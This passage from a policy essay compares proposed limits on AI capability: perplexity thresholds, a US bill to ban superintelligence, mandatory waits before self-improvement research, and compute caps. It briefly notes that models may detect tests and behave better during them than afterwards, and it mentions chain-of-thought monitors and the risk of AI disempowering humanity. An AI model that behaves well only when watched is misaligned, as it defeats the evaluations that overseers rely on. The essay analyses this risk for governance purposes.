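Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested how a first limit might work. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the perplexity limit would be a minimum. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

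Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. By then, current ways of checking alignment will probably work less well, and models will probably be better at noticing when they are being tested. Developers may have little time to agree on a limit in that range. At the recent rate of decline that Cotra and colleagues calculated, OpenAI would get from 0.76, where its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70 in less than five months. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, the same drop would have taken nearly three years.

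Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its models look closer to any limit. One model could therefore break the limit while an equally good one complied. OpenAI staff correctly replied that this was easy to fix, since developers can divide the loss by the number of characters rather than tokens. It would be harder to agree on a test text that no developer had used in training.

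A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not reflect what developers do after pretraining. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow all such training. If Mowshowitz is right about where OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from, a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress, including the reasoning models.

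Stein-Perlman also expects developers to find ways to worsen a model's perplexity while hardly reducing its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that this kind of deliberate sabotage would work, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate than perplexity.

In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other computer systems. O'Shei would instead test models in isolated environments to see whether they complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely. These tests measure danger more directly, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Perplexity does not depend on good behaviour in this way, so a workable threshold would probably need both kinds of measurement.

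### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a legal limit on how intelligent AI can become. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks, or AI that someone could easily modify to have them. The ban would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would pause until the department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

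Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the threshold as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, without the word "match". A ban on AI that matches people would cover what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, which is far below their threshold for superintelligence. Neither version specifies which people AI should be compared with. If the comparison is with the median person, a prosecutor could argue that today's best systems already qualify, while a defence lawyer could point to their weakness at continual learning. If it is with the best expert in each field, companies could build much more capable systems before reaching the limit. The disempowerment clause targets danger rather than a level of ability, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

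If the ban worked everywhere, it would rule out Ruth's world as well as Karim's, because her machines slightly outperform the best experts. It would still allow specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. If one foreign developer ignored the ban, its lead would grow while the developers that obeyed made no progress. The bill therefore directs the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls.

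Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

### A speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow AI's progress without setting a final limit on its intelligence. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models.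 This wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period lengthens the generation time, Ord's term for the length of each round of self-improvement. The table assumes that each round raises ability by 30% and that the wait adds its full length to the round.

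| Length of a round without a wait | Growth in a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| One month | 23-fold | 9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| One week | 870,000-fold | 96-fold | 2.7-fold |

A wait has little effect unless rounds become short, when its effect is enormous, so it mainly protects against a sudden explosion. The table overstates the effect, because people and older models can continue the research during the wait. Ability keeps growing in every case, so even a speed limit that worked perfectly would only delay Karim's world.

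The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 90 days would add about 18 months. Even 18 months would help only if researchers could use the time to find out where the danger begins.

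The longer wait would also be much harder for a company to adopt alone. A rival that ignored a 14-day rule would gain two weeks per generation, which Anthropic can probably tolerate. A rival that ignored a 90-day rule could gain a year and a half over six generations.

### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants them to encourage "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist would be highly intelligent but narrow.

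Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power AI developers use and set hard caps on it, both for training models and for running them. Security features built into AI chips, which only a handful of companies make, would help to enforce the caps. Anyone who built AI that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for the harm it did, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability.

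If this worked, it would rule out independent machines that outperform people at everything, while keeping many of the medical and scientific benefits. But autonomy is easy to add. A user can turn a general question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to software that acts on its answers and reports the results back. Companies already run such agents in teams of thousands.

A fixed cap on computing power would also limit AI less as software improved. Forethought's estimated 12 orders of magnitude of software progress could in principle all happen under the cap, though researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and a developer that broke the rules would become harder to find because it would need fewer chips each year.

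### What a limit could cost

If very high intelligence would have been safe, the benefits lost by limiting it depend on the returns to intelligence. In the illustrative model used earlier, a limit of two orders of magnitude above people instead of six reduces the greatest possible effect from 63 times to 4 times if returns are high, but only from 2 times to 1.3 times if they are low. A permanent ban gives up benefits that a speed limit would only delay. Delay also does harm. For example, Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

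Bensinger and colleagues, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. For anyone who thinks this even moderately likely, avoiding it matters much more than finding cures sooner. A government can also raise a limit that proves too low, while extinction is permanent. This is the best argument for a limit, but it assumes that a government would raise the limit when the evidence justified it, and that no one else would break it first.

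Stein-Perlman doubts researchers will soon find strong evidence that continuing is safe. He also warns that a limit on finished models would let better algorithms accumulate unused. If the limit ended, or if another country stole the algorithms, AI could suddenly become far more capable. He would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before using new models.

Newton points out that no individual company or country can impose a worldwide limit, and that the means of enforcing one don't exist yet. A paper from the research organisation RAND, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States keep its options open because the path to superintelligence is uncertain. RAND wants the country to learn to monitor AI systems at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying possible agreements, and secure a geopolitical advantage. Seeking that advantage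 could make rivals reluctant to accept a shared limit. Any international limit would need a way to verify compliance, and governments could start developing one before they agreed on where to set the limit.
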